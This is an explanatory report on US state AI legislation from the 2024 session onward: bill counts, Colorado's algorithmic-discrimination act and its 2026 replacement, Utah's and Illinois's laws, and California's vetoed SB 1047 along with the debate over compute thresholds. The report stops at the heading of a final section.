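# US state AI legislation in the 2024 session

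## Why the states acted in 2024, how many bills they wrote, and whether it was their job

In 2024, lawmakers in about 45 US states introduced between 450 and 700 bills on artificial intelligence (AI), depending on the tracker, and about a hundred became law. Congress passed no general AI law that year, so the states wrote most of the new US rules. Their bills ranged from prison terms for people who make AI-generated images of child sexual abuse to safety duties for companies that train the largest models. Many bills only set up a committee to study AI.

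### How a state bill becomes law, and why so many came at once

A state bill goes through much the same process as a bill in Congress. A member introduces it, a committee amends it or lets it die, both chambers vote on it (Nebraska has only one), and the governor signs or vetoes it. Most states have far less time than Congress to do this. Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2024 state legislative sessions* lists 46 legislatures that hold a regular session every year. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold theirs only in odd-numbered years, so they had none in 2024. Ten legislatures work full-time. Most of the others sit for two to six months, according to the American Dental Education Association's *State Legislatures Overview*. They have small staffs and members who mostly hold other jobs, and their bills tend to move quickly. Some sessions are even shorter, such as Wyoming's, which lasts 20 days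 in even-numbered years according to Gigafact's *Does SD have one of the shortest legislative sessions?* (2026).

The time between a law's signing and its taking effect varies. Utah's AI act took effect on May 1, 2024, within weeks of signing, while Colorado's lawmakers set a date of February 1, 2026 for theirs, as noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan body that serves lawmakers and their staff in all fifty states. A long delay gives companies time to prepare and legislators time to change the law before anyone has to obey it. Colorado's legislators later postponed theirs.

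OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks before most legislatures opened their 2023 sessions, so the 2024 sessions were the first that legislators had a full year to prepare for. States had also moved ahead of Congress on technology before. BSA's *2024 State Summary on AI* (2024), from a trade group for business software companies, cites two precedents: all fifty states passed laws between 2002 and 2018 requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, and twenty states passed general consumer privacy laws between 2018 and 2024. Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* reported in February 2024 that some of the most prominent sponsors of AI bills had worked on privacy first and seemed determined not to repeat the inaction on social media.

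One-party government may have helped a little. *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, counted 40 states where one party held the governorship and both chambers. Those states passed 89 percent of the year's technology laws, but they made up 80 percent of all states, so the effect cannot have been large. Both parties pursued AI legislation. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, found that Democratic legislatures produced 66 percent of the 2024 bills and Republican ones 28 percent. Among the bills that passed, the gap was narrower, at 53 percent to 43 percent.

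Members of Congress also wrote over 150 AI bills across 2023 and 2024, by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's count, and none became law. Those that moved at all typically stalled in committee, according to *Year in Review*, a summary of 2024 by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

### Counting the bills

There is no official count of AI bills, and unofficial counts differ, partly because they end on different dates. BSA had found 407 bills by February 7, 2024, compared with 67 a year earlier, and 693 by October. Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024), published on October 15, still gave the outdated figure of 407 as the year's total. Counts of new laws vary even more. Pluribus News' *6 major AI bills passed in ‘24* (2024) reported that the government affairs firm MultiState had recorded 55 around the middle of the year. MultiState's *Artificial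 Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives a final figure of 99.

Differing definitions account for much of the rest. BSA's total includes over 300 bills on deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, of something a person did not say or do. NCSL listed those separately (*State Legislative Update*, 2024), although its general list also includes some election deepfake laws. NCSL's count is broader in other ways. It includes resolutions that legislators adopt as well as bills that governors sign, and it covers budget acts that contain an AI item. Its 2024 entries include a New Jersey Assembly resolution that urges AI companies to make voluntary commitments and Wyoming's general budget, which gives the state university money to build AI expertise.

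Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn used NCSL's data to count 470 bills proposed in 2024. DePaula, Gao and colleagues (2025) also used NCSL's data in *The evolving AI regulation space* and counted 79 that passed. The New York University center did its own tracking and counted 107 new laws in 41 states, a figure reported in LexisNexis' *States Enact Slew of Tech Legislation in 2024* (2024).

| Source | Counted up to | Bills introduced | Passed |
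|---|---|---|---|
| BSA, in Axios | February 7, 2024 | 407 | not given |
| MultiState, in Pluribus News | mid-2024 | nearly 650 | 55 |
| BSA | October 2024 | 693 | 113 |
| MultiState | end of 2024 | 635 | 99 |
| Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, from NCSL | 2024 sessions | 470 | not given separately |
| DePaula and colleagues, from NCSL | March 2025 | not given | 79 |
| NYU Center for Social Media and Politics | December 2024 | not given | 107 |

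The number of states varies for similar reasons. *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (IAPP, 2024), an open letter from state lawmakers, lists 31 states that had enacted AI laws or adopted resolutions, and separately lists at least 27 with deepfake laws. The ten extra states in the New York University figure are probably mostly states whose only AI laws dealt with deepfakes.

Counting resolutions with bills can badly distort the success rate when the totals are small. For 2023, BSA found 191 bills, 14 of which had become law by September. NCSL's *State Legislation Update* (2024) lists at least 115 bills and resolutions for the same year, 27 of them successful. The success rate is 7 percent by BSA's count and up to 23 percent by NCSL's, though NCSL's later cut-off must explain some of the gap. The trackers agree much better for 2024, when roughly one bill in six passed.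 BSA's figures and MultiState's both give 16 percent, and dividing the 79 measures from NCSL's data by the 470 gives 17 percent.

### What the new laws covered

Few of those hundred or so laws imposed requirements on private companies. By BSA's count, 71 of the 113 concerned deepfakes, and such laws mostly target people who make or spread them. Thirty-three states also set up task forces or directed existing committees to study AI.

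Many other measures dealt with the government's own use of AI. Maryland now requires each unit of state government to list the high-risk AI systems it runs and assess their impact. New Hampshire bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. The size of this group depends heavily on how bills are sorted. BSA found a little over 40 proposals on government use, while *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an NCSL report (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024), found more than 150. NCSL often gives one bill several labels, which probably explains part of the difference.

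DePaula and colleagues read all 79 measures and judged that only about 11 percent, or eight or nine laws nationwide, regulated business and industry. They call the analysis preliminary, but Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) also shows few such laws. It found 20 bills on automated decision-making, and governors signed two: Colorado's act and an Illinois law against discrimination by employers that use AI. Only Colorado's reached across many industries. The pattern held in 2025, when 28 of 144 new laws placed duties on the private sector and 67 dealt with deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

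Bills that regulate companies usually separate the developer, a company or person that builds an AI system or substantially modifies one, from the deployer, which uses the system on others. A software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a developer, and the employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, a report for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, attribute the split to differences in what each knows and controls. The developer chooses the training data and can test the system before selling it, but often cannot see how customers use it. The deployer can see that and deals with the applicant directly, but may know nothing about the training unless the developer shares it. Bills therefore tend to ask developers for testing and documentation, and deployers for notices to the people affected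 and monitoring during use. A company can be both, for instance if it buys a system and substantially modifies it.

The bills that followed took three approaches:

- Colorado's act regulates AI in consequential decisions, those with a significant effect on someone's access to, or terms for, things like work, credit, housing, insurance or health care. Rice and colleagues found this the most common design among the broader bills.
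- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, whatever their customers used them for.
- Tennessee's law on cloned voices and the election deepfake laws each deal with a particular harm.

### States or Congress

The states' defenders argue that waiting for a federal law meant, in practice, going without one, while people were already losing job offers because of software or finding their faces in fake pornography. They add that fifty legislatures can try different rules and fix the ones that work badly. Colorado offers some support for this. MultiState's *Summer School* reported in the summer of 2024 that the state's lawmakers had conceded, within months of passing their AI act, that it would need amendments before it took effect. But Daniel Urquhart, Alabama's secretary of information technology, called the act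 "very punitive" and warned other states' legislators against rigid rules for a technology that was still changing.

Supporters of a single federal rule argue mainly that conflicting state rules are expensive to follow. A developer that sells the same model in every state would have to keep separate versions or build everything to the strictest standard, which would let one legislature regulate the whole country. DePaula and colleagues call the 2024 laws a patchwork and report that states define AI differently or not at all, which makes it hard for businesses to plan. Small firms may suffer most. Todd O'Boyle of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress told Axios that red tape on new models would cement the biggest companies' lead.

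The cost argument looks overstated for 2024. Only eight or nine laws nationwide applied to business, so companies did not yet have many state rules to reconcile. Legislators also copied from one another. Colorado's act largely mirrors a bill that nearly passed in Connecticut, eleven other states considered similar bills, and a BSA director told Axios that much of the deepfake language was alike across states. Rice and colleagues found broad agreement on the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, although most of the bills they studied never became law. The argument gets stronger as more states legislate, and it is much stronger for some rules than for others. A rule about how a company trains a model has effects outside the state that passes it, while a rule about how Denver landlords choose tenants mostly governs conduct within Colorado, which has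 always regulated landlords.

Congress could settle the dispute through preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and it has tried several times. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November. That attempt also failed.

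In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. However, a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since then, contends that a federal agency cannot do it either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The claim about agencies is more open to argument. Agency rules can override state law where Congress has given the agency that power, so a court would have to look for the power in an existing statute. The order did not much deter legislators. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried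 to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing the kind of rules Trump had warned them against.

In March 2026 the White House followed the order with a framework of the "minimally burdensome" federal policies it wanted Congress to enact in place of state rules. The administration defended it by pointing to laws in Democratic states, including Colorado's act (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). Members of Congress then began to draft bills that, unlike the 2025 moratorium, would replace state rules with federal ones. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House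 Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Much would depend on how courts read those words. They would almost certainly invalidate a law like SB 1047 and would probably uphold an election deepfake law. Colorado's original act, which imposed duties on both developers and deployers, might have survived only in part.

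A Senate draft that emerged in September went further on both federal regulation and preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of AI bills before the two chambers that month. By early December 2026, Congress had still not enacted a general preemption law. Democrats had won the November midterm elections, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast that change, though a federal standard had become a real possibility.

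## Regulating AI decisions about people: Colorado's duty of care and Utah's disclosure rule

The case for regulating how AI is used is that software that scores people does little damage until a company uses it to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Discrimination in those decisions was already illegal, but rejected applicants who don't know a tool was involved have little reason to bring a claim and little evidence to support one. A faulty tool can also repeat the same mistake at every company that buys it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that consumer advocates were pointing to discrimination in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance prices.

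Human managers also discriminate, and they don't have to write an impact assessment before making a decision. A law that covers only AI may therefore lead employers to return to methods that are no fairer and harder to inspect. Colorado's legislators accepted that risk and wrote the broadest state AI law of 2024.

### What Colorado's 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to high-risk AI systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. It listed eight fields for these decisions: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so the act could still cover a system when a person made the final choice.

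Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of AI and disfavors people in a legally protected group. A company that took reasonable care did not breach this duty, even if the result was discriminatory.

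Suppose a Denver employer with 200 staff buys a tool that ranks résumés, and a recruiter rejects a Colorado applicant the tool ranked near the bottom.

The vendor, as developer, would have had to give the employer documentation of the tool's intended uses, the type of data used to train it, its known limitations, and how the vendor had tested it for discrimination. The vendor would also have had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known customer.

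As the deployer, the employer would have needed a risk management program, judged partly against the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would have had to complete an impact assessment when it deployed the tool, every year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the tool's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the employer had done about that risk. A separate annual review had to check that the tool was not discriminating. The employer also had to publish a statement on its website and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

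Before the decision, the employer had to notify the applicant that AI would play a substantial part in it. After the rejection, the employer had to give the principal reasons, explain how and to what degree the tool contributed, and identify the data it used and where that data came from. The applicant could then correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's act. Applicants could not sue under it, though they could still use existing discrimination law. A company that had met the act's specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

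Colorado's law counted insurers as compliant if they were already subject to the state's rules on algorithms, and banks if they were examined under equivalent standards. It also let companies withhold trade secrets. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, impact assessment and website statement if they used the tool as intended and did not train it on their own data, but they still had to give applicants the required notices, reasons and chance to appeal.

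### Passage and objections

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, and Governor Jared Polis, a fellow Democrat, signed it on May 17. In his signing letter, Polis praised the aim of preventing discrimination but said he was concerned about the effect on the AI industry and about rules differing from state to state. He had told reporters that the 2026 start date left "ample time" for improvements.

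The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process rushed, and the timetable supports that complaint. It also objected that the definition of AI could cover all software. That objection was weaker, because almost every duty applied only to systems that influenced consequential decisions. The main exception was a duty to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

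The association's best argument was that applicants cannot tell whether discrimination caused a rejection, so they could appeal any decision they disliked. The act did allow this, because an appeal can also catch a tool that has misread somebody's employment history. But an employer may reject hundreds of people for one opening, and the act put no limit on the cost of hearing all their appeals.

Consumer groups thought the act too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticized its enforcement provisions, its small business exemption and its protection of trade secrets. He traced the act to model legislation by Workday, an HR technology company, and said that, given this origin, it was still "as good as I could hope for". Workday welcomed the act and told The Colorado Sun that it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and elsewhere but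 not in Colorado.

The sponsors responded to the industry mainly by promising changes. In June 2024, Rodriguez joined Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser in a public letter committing to narrow the act before it took effect.

Connecticut's SB 2, which Rodriguez had drawn on, passed the state Senate but never came to a vote in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. Connecticut later passed an AI law with duties that began on October 1, 2026. Among other things, it requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

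### The lawsuit and the freeze

Colorado's legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025, so in a special session that August they moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In March 2026 Polis released a framework that removed the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans but kept the notices.

On April 9, before any bill had appeared, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued. xAI (2026) argued that the act violated the First Amendment by making developers conform their systems' speech to a "State-enforced orthodoxy". The duty of care applied only where AI helped make consequential decisions, and this argument is harder to make about a score that ranks job applicants than about a chatbot's answers.

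The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Relying on the Equal Protection Clause, it objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The act did exempt using AI solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. However, it covered only differences that were already unlawful, and federal employment law has recognized claims over unintentional effects since 1971.

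No court has ruled on these arguments. Weiser, the defendant, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting an investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules to implement the law.

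The legislature still had no replacement bill with two weeks left in the session. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, told Bloomberg Law that such timing was "par for the course" on a complex subject (*Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

### What the replacement kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, whereas the 2024 act required only that it could affect the outcome. The bill lists ranking as a way of affecting an outcome, so the résumé tool will normally be covered. Legal services are no longer among the covered fields.

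For the vendor and the 200-person employer, the two laws compare as follows:

| | 2024 act | Replacement, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Vendor and employer | Dropped |
| Vendor's documentation | Uses, training data, limitations, tests for discrimination | Uses, training data, known limitations, instructions for monitoring and human review, notice of material updates |
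| Risk program and annual impact assessment | Employer | Dropped |
| Public statement about high-risk systems | Vendor and employer | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Vendor and employer, within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice before the decision | Normally sent directly to the applicant | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of the rejection | Principal reasons, the tool's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days: a description of the decision and the tool's role, with details of the tool and data on request |
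| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

The employer no longer has to do most of the paperwork, and the applicant keeps most of the rights that follow a rejection. However, the applicant loses the express right to the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant might learn from a description of the tool's role that software ranked their résumé, but not why it ranked low.

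The employer can now refuse human review as commercially unreasonable, which partly meets the technology association's objection. But any review that does take place must meet a standard that the 2024 act did not set. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output.

The replacement has no exemption for small organizations, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. But the legislature has now dropped for everyone the duties that small deployers could skip under the 2024 act.

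The new act relies on existing discrimination law instead of the duty of care, and it sets out who pays. If the applicant wins a discrimination claim under state law, the vendor and the employer share fault according to their responsibility, and the vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended. A contract clause that shifts the cost of one party's own discrimination onto the other is void, so a large employer can no longer make its vendor cover the employer's share. This may matter more to vendors than the documentation rules. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

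The attorney general remains the only enforcer of the act's own requirements. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Colorado has many employers, lenders and landlords, so most are unlikely to hear from the state unless someone complains.

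### The unfinished rules

The new act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the explanations and human review by January 1, 2027. His office published a draft on August 11, revised it on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26.

Much of the argument is about how to tell whether a tool influenced a decision. Under the October draft, the state would presume that it did if the decision-maker looked at the tool's output and made a decision consistent with it. The employer could rebut this, for instance by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the presumption would also apply to a recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool. The objection is fair, because the statute requires an actual effect on the outcome. But only the employer knows how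 its recruiter reached the decision, and without some presumption, employers could avoid the act by having a person approve every ranking.

The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were issued. The attorney general's office instead said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Weiser leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to continue that approach. EPIC, the privacy group that has fought federal preemption, testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

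The suit was still pending in October, according to Mills, and on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan expected the new act to take effect on January 1. Because the April order also covers the new act, companies will then have duties that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. If he takes until the deadline to adopt the rules, xAI's request will not be due until late January, and enforcement is unlikely to begin before spring.

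xAI will probably have to change its case. The legislature removed the duty of care and the diversity exemption, which were the Justice Department's main targets. What remains mostly requires companies to disclose facts about their tools, and courts have often upheld requirements of that kind when the facts are uncontroversial.

The replacement's text repeals the 2024 act only from January 1, 2027, which appears to leave the old duties on the books from June 30, 2026 until then. The freeze has kept those duties from having any practical effect, and Colorado never enforced the act, which was the first broad state law on AI decisions.

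### Narrower laws in Illinois and Utah

Illinois' HB 3773, signed in August 2024, took effect on schedule on January 1, 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act and covers only employment. Employers may not use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use zip codes as a proxy for one, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The law does not require impact assessments or place separate duties on vendors. A rejected applicant can file a complaint with the state's human rights agency and eventually sue. Neither Colorado act allows this for violations of its own provisions.

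Utah's SB 149, which Governor Spencer Cox signed in March 2024, is lighter still. It deals mainly with generative AI that interacts with people, such as a customer service chatbot. The original version required businesses covered by the state's consumer protection laws to disclose that a customer was dealing with AI only if the customer asked. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors and accountants, had to disclose it without being asked, at the start of a conversation or before a written exchange. The state could impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

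The act also bars businesses from defending themselves against a consumer protection claim by blaming generative AI. If a shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy, the shop is as responsible as if an employee had done so. A court might well have reached the same result under existing law, but the provision means customers do not have to argue the point.

Utah's act would not help the applicant in the Colorado example. A résumé-ranking tool does not converse with anyone, so there is nothing to disclose. The act also gives no right to an explanation or an appeal. It regulates deception about AI and leaves AI's role in decisions to existing discrimination law.

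The more unusual part of Utah's act is the AI learning laboratory, run by a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's commerce department. The office chooses subjects to study and invites companies to take part. A participant that wants to test a product whose legal position is uncertain can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that it will monitor those risks. The agreement sets limits on the test, such as the number of users, and specifies the safeguards the company must keep. In return, the state can reduce fines or give the company time to fix violations before imposing penalties. Under the 2024 act, an agreement could last twelve months, with one extension of up to twelve more.

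The first agreement went to ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The office's study of the field then informed a 2025 law, HB 452, that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what their operators can do with users' data. This is a good argument for the laboratory, since legislators studied a product before writing rules for it. The weakness is that the office both recruits companies and negotiates their relief, so the public depends on it to reject promising but unsafe tests.

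Utah's legislators narrowed the disclosure duty in 2025 with SB 226. A business now has to answer only when a customer makes a "clear and unambiguous" request. Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, broadly those in which the AI collects sensitive data and gives personal advice, such as medical or financial advice, that someone might rely on for a significant decision. A business is protected from penalties under the disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it.

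## Regulating the most powerful models: California's SB 1047, its veto and the bills signed instead

Colorado's act regulated companies, such as employers and lenders, that use AI to judge people. It did not cover someone who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen. The case for regulating AI developers starts from dangers of this kind. Only a few developers can afford to train the models most able to cause a catastrophe, and a state can supervise a few companies far more easily than millions of users. The state also has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, because anyone can then copy them and the copies can't be recalled.

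Leading developers promised in 2023 to test their models for such dangers. But the promises were voluntary, so a company could abandon them when a competitor got ahead, and no regulator could enforce them. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to turn the promises into legal duties.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models." Training a covered model had to take more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. Few if any models on the market in 2024 met both conditions.

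Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned another company's covered model, or trained it further on new data, would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3×10^25 computing operations and spent more than $10 million. A startup that spent $2 million adapting a model would not have had those duties.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent critical harm. This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included the same casualties or damage caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the model's conduct would be a serious crime for a person. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

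Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. A shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, including the risk after someone modified the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

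Before release, the bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill barred the developer from releasing the model, or from using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This ban was the bill's strongest provision because the state could have gone to court to keep a model off the market.

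From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have barred retaliation against employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even about a model too small for its other rules to cover.

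The bill also covered data centers whose machines could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster of that capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Its operator would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to cut off access.

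The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the $150 million model, the maximums would have been $15 million and $45 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only skipped its audit could have faced a court order but not these penalties.

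### The August amendments and the final votes

That limit on penalties dates from August 2024, when Wiener accepted amendments, several of which Anthropic had requested. The amendments replaced a proposed state agency for frontier models with a nine-member board inside an existing agency, and removed a provision that would have made false statements to the proposed agency punishable as perjury. They also lowered the standard of conduct from "reasonable assurance" of safety to reasonable care, and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

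Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also supported the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach". The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, which both campaign on AI safety, and Economic Security Action California, a progressive advocacy group.

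OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks and that the bill could drive companies out of the state. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt universities and small companies that build on models with public weights, because large developers would stop publishing weights if they were held responsible for what others did with them.

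The amendments addressed part of Li's objection. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and the final definition of a derivative model, read literally, excluded copies that someone else fine-tuned for $10 million or less. But before publishing weights, a developer still had to consider how others might modify them. That requirement is reasonable for a model that could help make a weapon, but it might also have led cautious companies to withhold safe models.

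The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate agreed to the final version on August 29, each by roughly three to one.

### Newsom's reasons and Wiener's reply

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected first to the threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener answered that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The charge is fair, since a governor worried about smaller models could have asked for a lower threshold, but it does not show that smaller models are safe.

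Newsom's second argument was that the bill ignored how people used a model. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Wiener had no separate reply to this, but one can be found in the bill's text. The duties fell on the developer, so a business that ran a customer service chatbot on a covered model would have had none. Context also matters less for the harms SB 1047 targeted than for the ones Colorado addressed. A résumé tool does damage only when an employer relies on it, whereas a model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous wherever people can reach it.

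The governor also said that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. Wiener called any suggestion that it had no empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement is weak support, since other leading researchers opposed the bill. But Newsom's standard is hard to meet for disasters that have not happened yet, and he said in the same message that California should not wait for one before acting.

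Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. The bill already required a state agency to revise its computing thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while legislators could still amend the bill.

Newsom and Wiener agreed that California should act. Newsom rejected the view that the state had no role in addressing national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Wiener welcomed this but pointed out that the companies faced no binding US rules after the veto.

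### Whether computing power is a good proxy for danger

The best argument for a computing threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A law that applied only to models already proved dangerous could not require precautions during training. SB 1047 also used the threshold only to determine which developers had to test their models. Whether a model was too risky to release depended on the test results.

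A fixed computing threshold exempts increasingly capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Strong evidence of this came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. In 2026, SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained from scratch with that little computing, whatever it cost.

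This partly supports Newsom's side. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded 10^26. The models below that threshold were general models from one of the richest AI companies, not the small, specialized ones Newsom had warned about. They show that 10^26 was a poor measure of capability, but not that the danger had moved to small developers or that regulating particular uses would have worked better.

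The agency's power to update the threshold from January 2027 would have fixed only part of the problem. The agency could have lowered the computing test to, say, 5×10^25 operations, which would have covered the $120 million model from the earlier example. A model that took the same 9×10^25 operations but cost $70 million would have stayed exempt, because the agency could not change the $100 million minimum, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. As computing got cheaper, that minimum would have exempted increasingly powerful models unless the legislature lowered it.

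Newsom was therefore right that the threshold would age badly. A year after the veto, he signed a law with the same 10^26 figure.

### What came back in California, New York and Illinois

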